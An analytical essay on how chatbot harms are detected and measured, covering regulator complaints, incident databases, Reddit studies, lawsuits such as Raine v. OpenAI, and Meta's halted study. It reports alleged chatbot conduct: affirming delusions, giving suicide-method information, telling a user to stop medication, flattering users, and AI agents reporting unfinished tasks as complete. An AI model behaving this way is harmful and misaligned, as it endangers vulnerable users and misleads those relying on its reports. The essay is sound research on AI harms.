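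In other respects AI companies are better placed than drug regulators. They know how many accounts used each version, a denominator that a PRR lacks. They also have timestamped conversations, whereas Heckmann's assessors could hardly ever tell when a patient had started a drug. But the conversations usually don't show what happened to the user afterwards, so companies still depend on someone telling them.

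## Complaints, case reports and incident databases about AI

Someone who thinks a chatbot has harmed them or a relative can complain to the company or a government agency, contact a support group, tell a doctor, talk to a journalist or post about it online. No organisation collects all of these reports. Reiter notes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that Britain and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents involving medicines and medical devices, but have no comparable rule for chatbots.

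| Where the report goes | Who reports | Who is missing | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company support | Users who find a way to make contact | People who have died, and many who have quit | Yes, but outsiders usually don't |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Mostly Americans who know it takes complaints | People who don't blame the chatbot | Not necessarily |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers who pass on news articles | Anyone whose story no outlet covered | Yes, if it looks |
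| Human Line Project | Users and families who find the group | People who still believe what the chatbot told them | Only what the group publishes or passes on |
| Medical case reports | Doctors who notice chatbot use and write it up | Patients whose doctors never asked | Yes, if it reads the journals |
| Social media | Users willing to describe their trouble in public | People who don't post | Yes, if it looks |

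### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

In March 2025, a mother in Utah told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that her son was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not complained to OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number for the company.

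Gizmodo obtained her complaint and several others through a public records request and printed them in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. The FTC had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year. Many had nothing to do with mental health. People complained that they had trouble cancelling subscriptions, lost money to fake ChatGPT sites, or followed bad instructions that made a puppy sick or burned their skin. TechCrunch's *Several users reportedly complain to FTC that ChatGPT is causing psychological harm* reports that at least seven people had complained of severe delusions, paranoia or emotional crises since November 2022.

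Even if only a tenth of ChatGPT's about 700 million weekly users were American, 93 complaints would be about one for every 750,000 American users. Far more than 93 Americans must have had problems with ChatGPT that year, if only with their subscriptions, so the figure mostly shows how rarely people report such problems to the FTC.

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that a later records request produced about 200 complaints against AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A few came from people who had confused xAI with cryptocurrency services. The FTC uses complaints to decide what to investigate and to warn consumers about fraud, but it doesn't respond to each one. One Anthropic customer wrote to the FTC after the company's support staff didn't answer repeated messages. People who get help from a company have less reason to write to the government, so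 the FTC's files probably overrepresent companies with poor customer support.

Neither outlet could verify the complaints, and some are hard to interpret. Someone in North Carolina wrote that OpenAI had stolen their "soulprint". A complaint from Washington State ends by describing its contents as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote at least part of it. Anyone who discarded incoherent complaints would discard both, although a person whose delusions a chatbot had fed would be expected to write incoherently. The same is true of a person who was already ill, so the complaints are better evidence of the writers' condition than of its cause.

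Some reports counted as complaints are also testimonials, because they describe a benefit. One person told the FTC that a psychiatrist had seen them improving with the help of GPT-4o, and had to adjust their medication after OpenAI removed the model.

### Support groups and doctors

The Human Line Project supports people who have been through a crisis involving a chatbot, and it publishes their stories along with cases from the news. It also helped Stanford researchers study transcripts of 19 people's conversations with chatbots, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. Transcripts are much better evidence than complaints because they show what the chatbot wrote. But a person usually hands over a transcript only after they or their family have realised that something went wrong. The 19 cases can therefore show how such conversations develop, but not how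 common they are or how many people never come out of the crisis.

Doctors have begun to publish case reports of what the press calls AI psychosis. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) find that these cases mostly involve delusions, often grandiose ones, and rarely hallucinations. They also find that most cases began with everyday use and developed gradually. They warn that dramatic cases are the most likely to reach journalists and medical journals, that the literature comes mainly from rich English-speaking countries, and that nobody knows how many people use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. A doctor may also be unable to tell whether the chatbot caused a delusion or only became its subject.

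Searching health records avoids some of this selection. Reiter describes a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues (2026), who searched psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 and found 38 cases in which chatbot use appeared to have caused harm, fewer than 0.1% of the patients. The study has a denominator, but it misses cases in which the patient didn't mention a chatbot or the clinician didn't write it down. If clinicians learned about chatbot use from only one in ten affected patients, the true number would be about 380.

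### From 77 news entries to three cases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Its 1,460 incidents come mostly from news articles, and 123 named volunteers supplied 84% of the submissions, or about 40 each. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that uses software to sort news stories. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

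*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps between a harm and a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each step, 1.6% would reach the database. The real losses are uneven. A database will probably include a shocking AI answer that spreads online but miss a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

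A rising count of incidents could mean that AI is doing more harm per use, that people are using it more, or that the press is paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations. In their method, an analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how much each has grown.

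Their main example concerns American users who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In how many of these conversations each year does the chatbot encourage such thoughts or fail to discourage them? They compared 2024 with 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| People harmed in those cases | 1 | 4 |
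| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Most of the 77 entries were duplicates or composite stories. The OECD's software groups articles published within four days of each other, so it may record a new incident when a lawsuit or follow-up article appears weeks after a death. Composite stories describe a general tendency, such as chatbots' poor answers about self-harm, rather than something that happened to a particular person.

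Composite entries distorted the AI Incident Database even more. A language model found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those instances came from two composite entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. Only six of the 12 entries described individual cases.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of conversations seeking support that got a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%, although the total number of bad responses grew. They call this pattern "mitigating", but give it a probability of only 59%, with 32% for a trend too unclear to classify and 10% for a rise in both exposure and harm per conversation. The raw entries in the OECD monitor could mislead readers into concluding that each conversation had become about three times as dangerous,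 because entries rose almost tenfold while conversations rose threefold.

If the reports are accurate, the three cases give a lower bound on harm and some detail about how it can happen. Chatbots may have harmed more than a handful of Americans in this way. The question concerns the number of conversations, including those in which someone got a terrible answer and recovered, which give journalists little to report. Even a death enters the monitor only if relatives find the conversations, connect them with the death and talk about it publicly.

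The estimate of four million, by contrast, probably overstates the number of people who came to serious harm. It takes the results of OpenAI's tests of how its models handled challenging conversations about suicide and applies them to all conversations about suicide on every chatbot. Most real conversations are presumably easier than the test cases, and most bad responses don't lead to an injury. The true number could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

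### Harms that people describe on Reddit

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for harms that never make the news. The team, based mostly at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about AI harms and sorted them into 12 categories. The largest, with 45% of the posts, was user frustration. Another 14% described psychological distress. (A post could belong to several categories.)

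Two researchers checked 100 posts, 50 that the model had accepted as describing an AI harm and 50 that it had rejected. It had classified 35 of the accepted posts and 49 of the rejected ones correctly. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts don't describe an AI harm, though the later sorting should have removed some of them. The model also rejected about five million posts, and if it was wrong about one in 50 of those, it missed roughly 100,000 harm posts. The paper reports that the model found 97% of the harm posts in the sample, but across the whole collection the figure would be nearer 80%.

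Posts about grief over a lost AI companion rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Rowe and colleagues could see such changes in the data within days. More than half of these posts came from three forums, so they are better evidence of when people were upset than of how many people were.

Some of the posts describe harms that a company would not find in its usage records. One user had confided intrusive thoughts to a chatbot and later deleted the account, but was still terrified that the police would see the conversations. Others complained that AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, had reported unfinished tasks as complete. Users can post about this only after they notice it, so the posts don't include anyone who still believes the task is done.

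Reddit's users are younger, more male, more American and better educated than the public. Using Reddit posts to compare products can also mislead. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that discussions associated Claude more with security risks, Gemini with privacy, and GPT with safety and fairness. These differences may partly reflect what people use each chatbot for. The researchers collected top-ranking posts, so users' votes helped determine which complaints they saw.

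### Pooling individual reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system through which anyone affected by a particular AI product could report a bad experience at any time. Unlike Reddit posts, these reports would be written to help evaluate the product. The organisation running the system would decide in advance which patterns should lead to action, then pool the reports and look for patterns. That organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. A developer can check reports against its own records and fix the product, but it can also ignore or conceal what it finds. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but may lack data and money.

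Pooling reports can reveal recurring faults that look like accidents when seen one at a time. A doctor who finds a wrong dose in notes written by an AI tool may just correct it. If the hospital groups such corrections by subject, it might discover that the tool often makes mistakes about drugs that patients must take on a schedule.

The organisation could also test whether one group suffers more harm than others. If it ran 52 independent weekly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dai and colleagues describe an earlier method of theirs that uses a *sequential test*, which sets a stricter threshold to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the organisation checks.

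Some groups may also report more readily than others. If teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but send 25% of the reports, they send three times as many reports per user as adults. As with letters of praise and complaints, that ratio mixes a difference in harm with a difference in reporting rates. The earlier method handles this by assuming a limit on how far reporting rates can differ. If harmed teenagers are at most twice as likely to report as harmed adults, then harm must be at least 1.5 times as common among teenagers. If they could be four times as likely to report, the data no longer show that teenagers suffer more harm. The conclusion depends on the assumed limit, which readers can see and dispute.

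Dai and colleagues offer less help with false reports. They accept that people may try to manipulate the system, as crowds do when they flood a film or game with bad reviews. They suggest investigating a subset of reports, or paying only for those that describe a real problem. If the organisation checked a random 40 of 400 reports and found that ten were false, it could estimate that about 100 of the 400 were false. Checking works best where the reports include transcripts that the developer can match with its records. Payment might discourage fakes, but it might also attract people who hunt for faults they would never have met in ordinary use.

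Dai and colleagues think that social media worked as a crude version of their system during the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Likes and reposts on X showed that many users had seen the same flattery from the model, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives with spiritual delusions, and OpenAI took no comparable public step. Dai and colleagues suspect that individual stories on Reddit put less pressure on the company. They also acknowledge that the explanation may be simpler, since OpenAI could fix the flattery by restoring the old model but had no such quick remedy for the delusions.

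### Adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme

Au Yeung and colleagues would prefer to adapt Britain's existing Yellow Card scheme to collect reports of mental health harms related to AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the scheme, which patients and health workers use to report suspected side effects. Au Yeung and colleagues also want doctors who see a patient with new psychosis or mania to ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs. Doctors would ask which systems the patient uses, for how long, whether at night, and what happens when the patient stops.

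The MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* explains that the scheme already accepts reports about software and AI that count as medical devices. The makers of such devices must also monitor them after launch. A general-purpose chatbot that someone uses as a therapist is different because its developer doesn't sell it as a medical device.

People may not use a reporting channel even when one exists. Many British doctors now use AI tools that listen to appointments and write the notes, and the MHRA encourages them to report suspected inaccuracies, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. Yet its Yellow Card scheme received only five reports about these tools in 12 months. When the *Health Service Journal* searched the reporting website, it found only three of the 23 registered suppliers, according to Patient Safety Learning. A similar scheme for chatbots would at least need to list the products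 people use.

It would also need an agreed definition of a case. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that people use "AI psychosis" for anything from a chatbot's ordinary mistakes to mania, and that patients may interpret their experience through a label they first saw online. Publicity could therefore change both how many people report and what they report.

### What incident laws cover

American states have started to require incident reports from AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, and a similar law will take effect in Illinois the same day, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

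The California and New York laws generally don't cover ordinary harm to a user. Mengesha and colleagues describe both as covering only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over AI, and only at a handful of leading developers. Developers would not have to report that a man lost his job during a delusion reinforced by a chatbot, or that a woman died after following a chatbot's advice about her medication. They also don't have to make the reports they file public.

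The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, as well as providers and users of AI in high-risk settings, to report serious incidents. But Mengesha and colleagues say that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would consider serious, and that no authority has to combine or publish the reports.

American operators of self-driving cars have a broader duty to report incidents, including crashes that put someone in hospital, set off an airbag or require a tow truck. They reported 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved damage to property. Researchers can compare these counts with the miles driven, and the counts don't depend on press coverage. A similar rule for chatbots could require developers to report every credible complaint that a conversation contributed to a death or a hospital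 stay. It would still miss people who never complain, whereas a car's operator usually knows about a crash.

### Whether these reports are only anecdotes

A developer might object that nearly all of this evidence is anecdote amplified by the press, and there is a good deal of truth in that. Cleaning the OECD's 77 entries left three cases, some complaints to the FTC may stem from the complainant's illness, and a famous lawsuit will prompt more reports. These sources cannot show that chatbots commonly cause psychosis, because they do not include the total number of chatbot users.

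Publicity can't explain every report. The Utah mother complained in March 2025, the same month Altman and his colleagues received the many emails from users who thought ChatGPT was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Three other complaints printed by Gizmodo describe distressing conversations with ChatGPT that April. Dai and colleagues trace press coverage of the Reddit threads about spiritual delusions to a *Rolling Stone* article published in May. The complaints to the FTC were angry or frightened and the emails to OpenAI were grateful, but both described a chatbot confirming beliefs that had lost touch with reality.

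A company can decide to investigate a reported harm without knowing how common it is, provided that the harm would be serious, a chatbot could plausibly contribute to it, and investigating would take little effort compared with the damage from missing it. After one credible report that ChatGPT had told a delusional man to stop his medication, OpenAI could have written a hundred similar opening messages and counted how often the model gave the same advice. Even if nine out of ten such checks found nothing, the tenth could uncover a fault in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Withdrawing a model would disrupt the many people who rely on it, so a company would first need to know how often the fault does harm.

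## Lawsuits as evidence of harm

In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over conversations, emails and research, and can make its executives testify under oath, whereas a company can leave a complaint unanswered. Lawsuits can therefore produce the most detailed public evidence of how chatbots may harm people. But that evidence concerns very few users, and much of what the public has read about their cases is allegations that no court has tested.

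### From an injury to a filed case

After Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, his father searched Adam's phone for an explanation. He expected it to be in text messages or social media, but found months of conversations with ChatGPT. If Adam had deleted them, or if nobody could have unlocked the phone, his parents might never have suspected the chatbot.

A family that suspects a chatbot caused harm still has to find a lawyer to sue. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, lost his 15-year-old son Mathias to suicide in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Lebanese security forces investigated the boy's devices and that the family heard nothing for three months. Habib eventually reached American lawyers, who sued OpenAI in October. He is the first plaintiff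 from the Middle East in the 33 coordinated cases, probably because few families there could find an American lawyer.

The claim must also be worth the cost. American lawyers for injured people usually take a share of the winnings, often a third. If a case would cost $1 million to bring to trial and has a 30% chance of success, a lawyer who takes a third breaks even only if the damages would be at least $10 million. A death might justify that risk, but a lost job or a broken friendship almost never would. Older American studies of medical malpractice and defective products found that fewer than 10% of victims took any legal action, and those victims usually knew which doctor or product to suspect.

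Lawyers who can choose among families will also tend to prefer the one with the most shocking transcript, so filed cases are a poor guide even to what a typical harmful conversation looks like.

### The cases against OpenAI and Character.AI

The 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI are all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, and its partners had filed about 16 suits against the company by mid-October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Tech Justice Law filed four of them on the same day, so, as with the Toyota complaints, a sudden rise in the number of lawsuits does not necessarily mean that harm has risen.

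Several suits concern suicide, including one in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Others concern medical advice. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice caused him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. The parents of the woman who died after cutting back her epilepsy medication allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes what is reportedly the first complaint to focus on disabled users.

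Some plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped a user hurt someone else. James Gates claims that it helped his wife plan how to kill him, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026). Another suit alleges that it encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss that case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

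Nine states have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and a federal judge sent its case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. These eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A state doesn't need a bereaved family to come forward, so its suit can include harms too small for a private lawyer to take on, such as bad tax advice and weakened critical thinking. But the eight states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints, so their suits shouldn't count as eight independent findings.

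In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

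### Adam Raine and Mathias Habib

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that over several months it came to give him information about suicide methods and offered to help write a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

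OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safety measures, violating the terms of use. It also said he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively.

Some of the 1,275 mentions of suicide may come from the referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence, because a message that refers someone to America's 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline mentions suicide. The exchange about leaving a sign is more informative than either side's count, because it suggests a specific way events could have gone differently, with a relative seeing the sign and stepping in. However, Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts suggest that he would have been at risk even without a chatbot.

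The Habib family's complaint concerns Mathias, who had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. After he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, the chatbot allegedly took on the role of a mentor and introduced dark existential ideas unprompted. In late March 2026 he asked it whether he should kill himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. It also alleges that on April 22 he told the chatbot he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and that the chatbot helped him.

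His father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had also written about "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. This could be a sign of the chatbot's influence, much as a distinctive injury lets doctors attribute a reaction to a drug. But "flourishing" is the usual English translation of "eudaimonia", a common word in Greek ethics, so he could have picked it up from a book. The complete logs would show who used these words first. The exchange about scheduling posts needs less interpretation because, if the logs confirm it, ChatGPT helped a boy who had told it he was about to die.

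In the coordinated cases, OpenAI argues more broadly that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that ChatGPT is a defective product because OpenAI chose to design it for emotional intimacy at the expense of safety. If OpenAI wins this argument, some claims could fail without anyone deciding whether the conversations contributed to a death.

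### Why verdicts and settlements are hard to interpret

Most lawsuits end before trial. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the cases which reach trial are neither a random nor a representative sample of all disputes. In their model, the two sides go to trial only if no settlement would leave both better off. This happens when the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

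$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

Here $P_p$ and $P_d$ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. $C$ is what a trial would cost the two sides together, $S$ is what settling would cost them, and $J$ is the damages at stake.

Suppose a family seeks $10 million, and a trial would cost the two sides $2 million more than a settlement. They go to trial if the family's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, show why this makes close cases more likely to go to trial. If the family's reading of the facts puts the case exactly on the legal borderline, and the defendant's reading is one standard deviation less favourable to the family, their estimates are 50% and 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. In a strong case, the same disagreement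 about the facts might give estimates of 99.9% and 97.7%, and the two sides settle.

Researchers have rarely been able to compare claims that went to trial with those that settled, because settlements leave little public information. Klerman and Lee say the best test is perhaps a study of medical malpractice in which experts reviewed claim files and judged whether a doctor had made an error. Claims with an error went to trial 10% of the time, and claims without one 23% of the time. At those rates, if half of all claims involved an error, only 30% of those that went to trial would. Anyone who looked only at trials would underestimate how often doctors made errors.

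The bias doesn't always run in that direction. In thirteenth-century English prosecutions, defendants were guilty in 82% of the cases that went to a verdict and in 37% of those that the parties had tried to settle. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) found in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that the average settlement in New York injury cases was very close to the average judgment, so the selection bias there may have been small. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs will tend to win half of all trials, has also had only modest support.

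An AI company has more at stake in a trial than one family does, since a loss could strengthen dozens of other claims. That gives it a reason to settle the cases it expects to lose and fight those it expects to win, so a series of trial victories for OpenAI would be weak evidence that ChatGPT is safe. If settlements keep the logs confidential, the public might also never read the worst conversations.

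A settlement is weak evidence of harm too. A company that faces $1 million in trial costs and a 10% chance of losing $10 million would save money on average by settling for less than $2 million.

Even a verdict is hard to turn into an estimate of how often chatbots do harm. Civil juries generally decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. Suppose a chatbot raised its users' risk of suicide by half. By the formula used earlier for rofecoxib, it would have caused a third of their suicides. If no one could tell from the logs which third, each family would have a 33% chance of being right, and all of them should lose. If the chatbot multiplied the risk by 2.5, it would have caused 60% of the suicides, and every family should win, including the 40% whose relative would have died anyway.

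### The study that Meta stopped

Social media lawsuits are the best example of what litigation can uncover. American school districts have sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat over harm to their students, and obtained internal documents from Meta through the lawsuits. Their lawyers describe the documents in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025).

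In late 2019, according to the brief, Meta designed an experiment called Project Mercury with the survey company Nielsen. It planned to ask a random group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with a group who kept using the apps as usual. The researchers would use surveys and records of how much people used the apps and their phones. This comparison would have provided the counterfactual that letters and complaints lack. An internal document described the design as "much higher quality" than outside research.

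In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, saying that negative media coverage of the company had biased participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether the coverage could really explain the whole effect. One employee worried that keeping quiet would look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

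Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In posts quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he wrote that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit, which doesn't reveal the effect of using it. He said the pilot was supposed to test whether the researchers could overcome this problem, and they couldn't. He added that published studies had found the same effect.

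Stone's objection has some merit. Nobody can quit Facebook without knowing it, so the experiment had no equivalent of a placebo, and a week is a short time. But Meta could have checked whether people who had thought Facebook harmless also felt better, and it could have published the pilot with a warning that participants' expectations might have affected the results. If other studies had already found the same effect, one more would have added little to what was known about Facebook. Meta's decision to stop is more informative, because a company that abandons studies with unwelcome results will be left with misleading evidence.

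The brief is also selective, because it was written to win a case. It quotes a Meta survey in which one in five teenagers said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves, but doesn't mention there how many felt better. It also contrasts Meta's public estimate that at most 0.05% of content broke its rules on suicide and self-harm with an internal survey in which 6.7% of users had seen such material in a week. Both figures could be right, because one counts content and the other counts people. If each post has an independent 0.05% chance of breaking the rules, someone who sees 140 posts a week has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one that does.

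Sworn testimony is harder for a company to shape. In the same litigation, Meta admitted under penalty of perjury that its software for detecting eating disorder content did not automatically delete any of it. Executives had told the public and Congress that Meta used such technology to find and remove this material.

### How legal risk affects research

Two juries found against Meta in the same week of March 2026. One in Los Angeles ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, and one in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties, according to the ABA Journal. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that the evidence included the halted study and other staff research. An AI company's lawyers could conclude from this either that the company should never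 shelve a worrying result or that it should never run such studies at all.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. She ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the confidentiality of legal advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

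Other courts have been more cautious. Field (2026) reports in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* that in January 2026 a federal judge in California said the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users. In July the District's Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supported Meta's request, says the court found no "clear and indisputable error", which is weaker than agreeing with her.

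Staff who expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read their emails may also describe a danger less plainly, and colleagues may then take it less seriously. In 2023 Meta began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year, after what an internal document called a "senior leadership-level legal escalation". One employee objected to giving the study a cute acronym because the study would sound more interesting if it leaked.

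Safety monitoring creates the same problem. The 377 flagged messages help the Raine family's case because they suggest that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger. If OpenAI had never scanned for self-harm, the family would have had no flags to cite, and the company could have argued more easily, as it does about the Florida shooting, that it could not have known. But it would also have had less chance of helping Adam.

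Legal risk can suppress research or compel it, depending on how courts treat companies that never looked for faults. Suppose a hidden fault would cost a company $30 million in damages and repairs if it found and fixed the fault early, and $50 million if it never looked. Research would then save the company money, but if never looking cost only $10 million, because plaintiffs could not prove that the company knew of the fault, a company that cared only about money would not look.

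The law tries to prevent companies from avoiding liability by not looking for risks. Under California product law, manufacturers must warn of risks they could have known about as well as those they did know about, and negligence covers dangers a company should have noticed. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October accuse it of insufficient safety testing, so the lack of research is part of their case. In practice, though, a failure to do research is much harder to show a jury than an internal email.

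AI companies still publish some unwelcome results. Anthropic reported that Claude users felt slightly less capable after six months, and that conversations with the potential to disempower people received more approval than average. These results suggest that legal risk has not stopped such research altogether, but they don't show how many studies AI companies have dropped. The public learned of one study that Meta dropped only through a lawsuit about five years later.

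### People whom chatbots kept from suicide

Techdirt, a blog about technology policy, has criticised coverage of chatbots and suicide for ignoring people whom chatbots kept from killing themselves. The legal system encourages this imbalance. A bereaved family can sue, and its complaint gives journalists a name, a transcript and a lawyer to interview, whereas someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue. The first stories also tend to rely on the family's account, because the company's formal answer usually arrives later. In the Raine case, it took about three months.

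Reporters could correct some of this by interviewing people who credit a chatbot with saving them. Those accounts would be testimonials, though, and most people who seriously consider suicide don't die by it. US government estimates imply that more than 250 adults seriously consider suicide each year for every one who dies. If 1,000 people at that average risk said a chatbot had saved them, and it had removed all their risk for a year, it would have prevented about four deaths. The number could be ten times higher if they were in far greater danger than average, as people who tell such stories may well be. Unlike a lawsuit over a suicide, where a death certainly occurred and its cause is in doubt, a rescue story leaves it uncertain whether the person would have died at all.

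Chatbots have more than a billion users and could still be preventing more suicides than they cause. The critics are right that readers can't judge the net effect from lawsuits. But a company can't excuse an avoidable death by pointing to people it helped if a safer design would have helped them too.

Under one of California's tests for defective products, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider whether a safer alternative was feasible and what users would lose by it. In a case like Raine, OpenAI would have to defend the way ChatGPT responds to suicidal users against an alternative, such as ending the conversation and putting the user in touch with a person. Evidence that some users are alive because the chatbot kept talking would then help OpenAI's defence. OpenAI is trying to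 avoid this test, in which that evidence would matter most, by arguing that ChatGPT is a service.

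## Rates and comparisons drawn from usage records

A jury weighing ChatGPT's benefits against its risks would need to know how often each occurs. Letters and lawsuits don't show this, because nobody knows how many similar users never wrote or sued. But AI companies usually have those users' conversations too. They can count how often something happens in a random sample of all conversations, which gives a rate with a known denominator.

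### How developers classify conversations

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so developers have a model read them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the company's tool for this, Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The software tallies the answers to questions with fixed answers. For open-ended questions, it groups similar answers and Claude describes each group. Researchers see only the descriptions and counts, and the software drops very small groups to protect users' privacy.

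If 500 conversations in a random sample of 250,000 show Claude encouraging a delusion, the rate is 0.2%, with a sampling error of less than 0.02 percentage points either way. All 500 count toward the rate, whether or not the users complained, pressed thumbs-up or quit the next day. Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment potential in much the same way.

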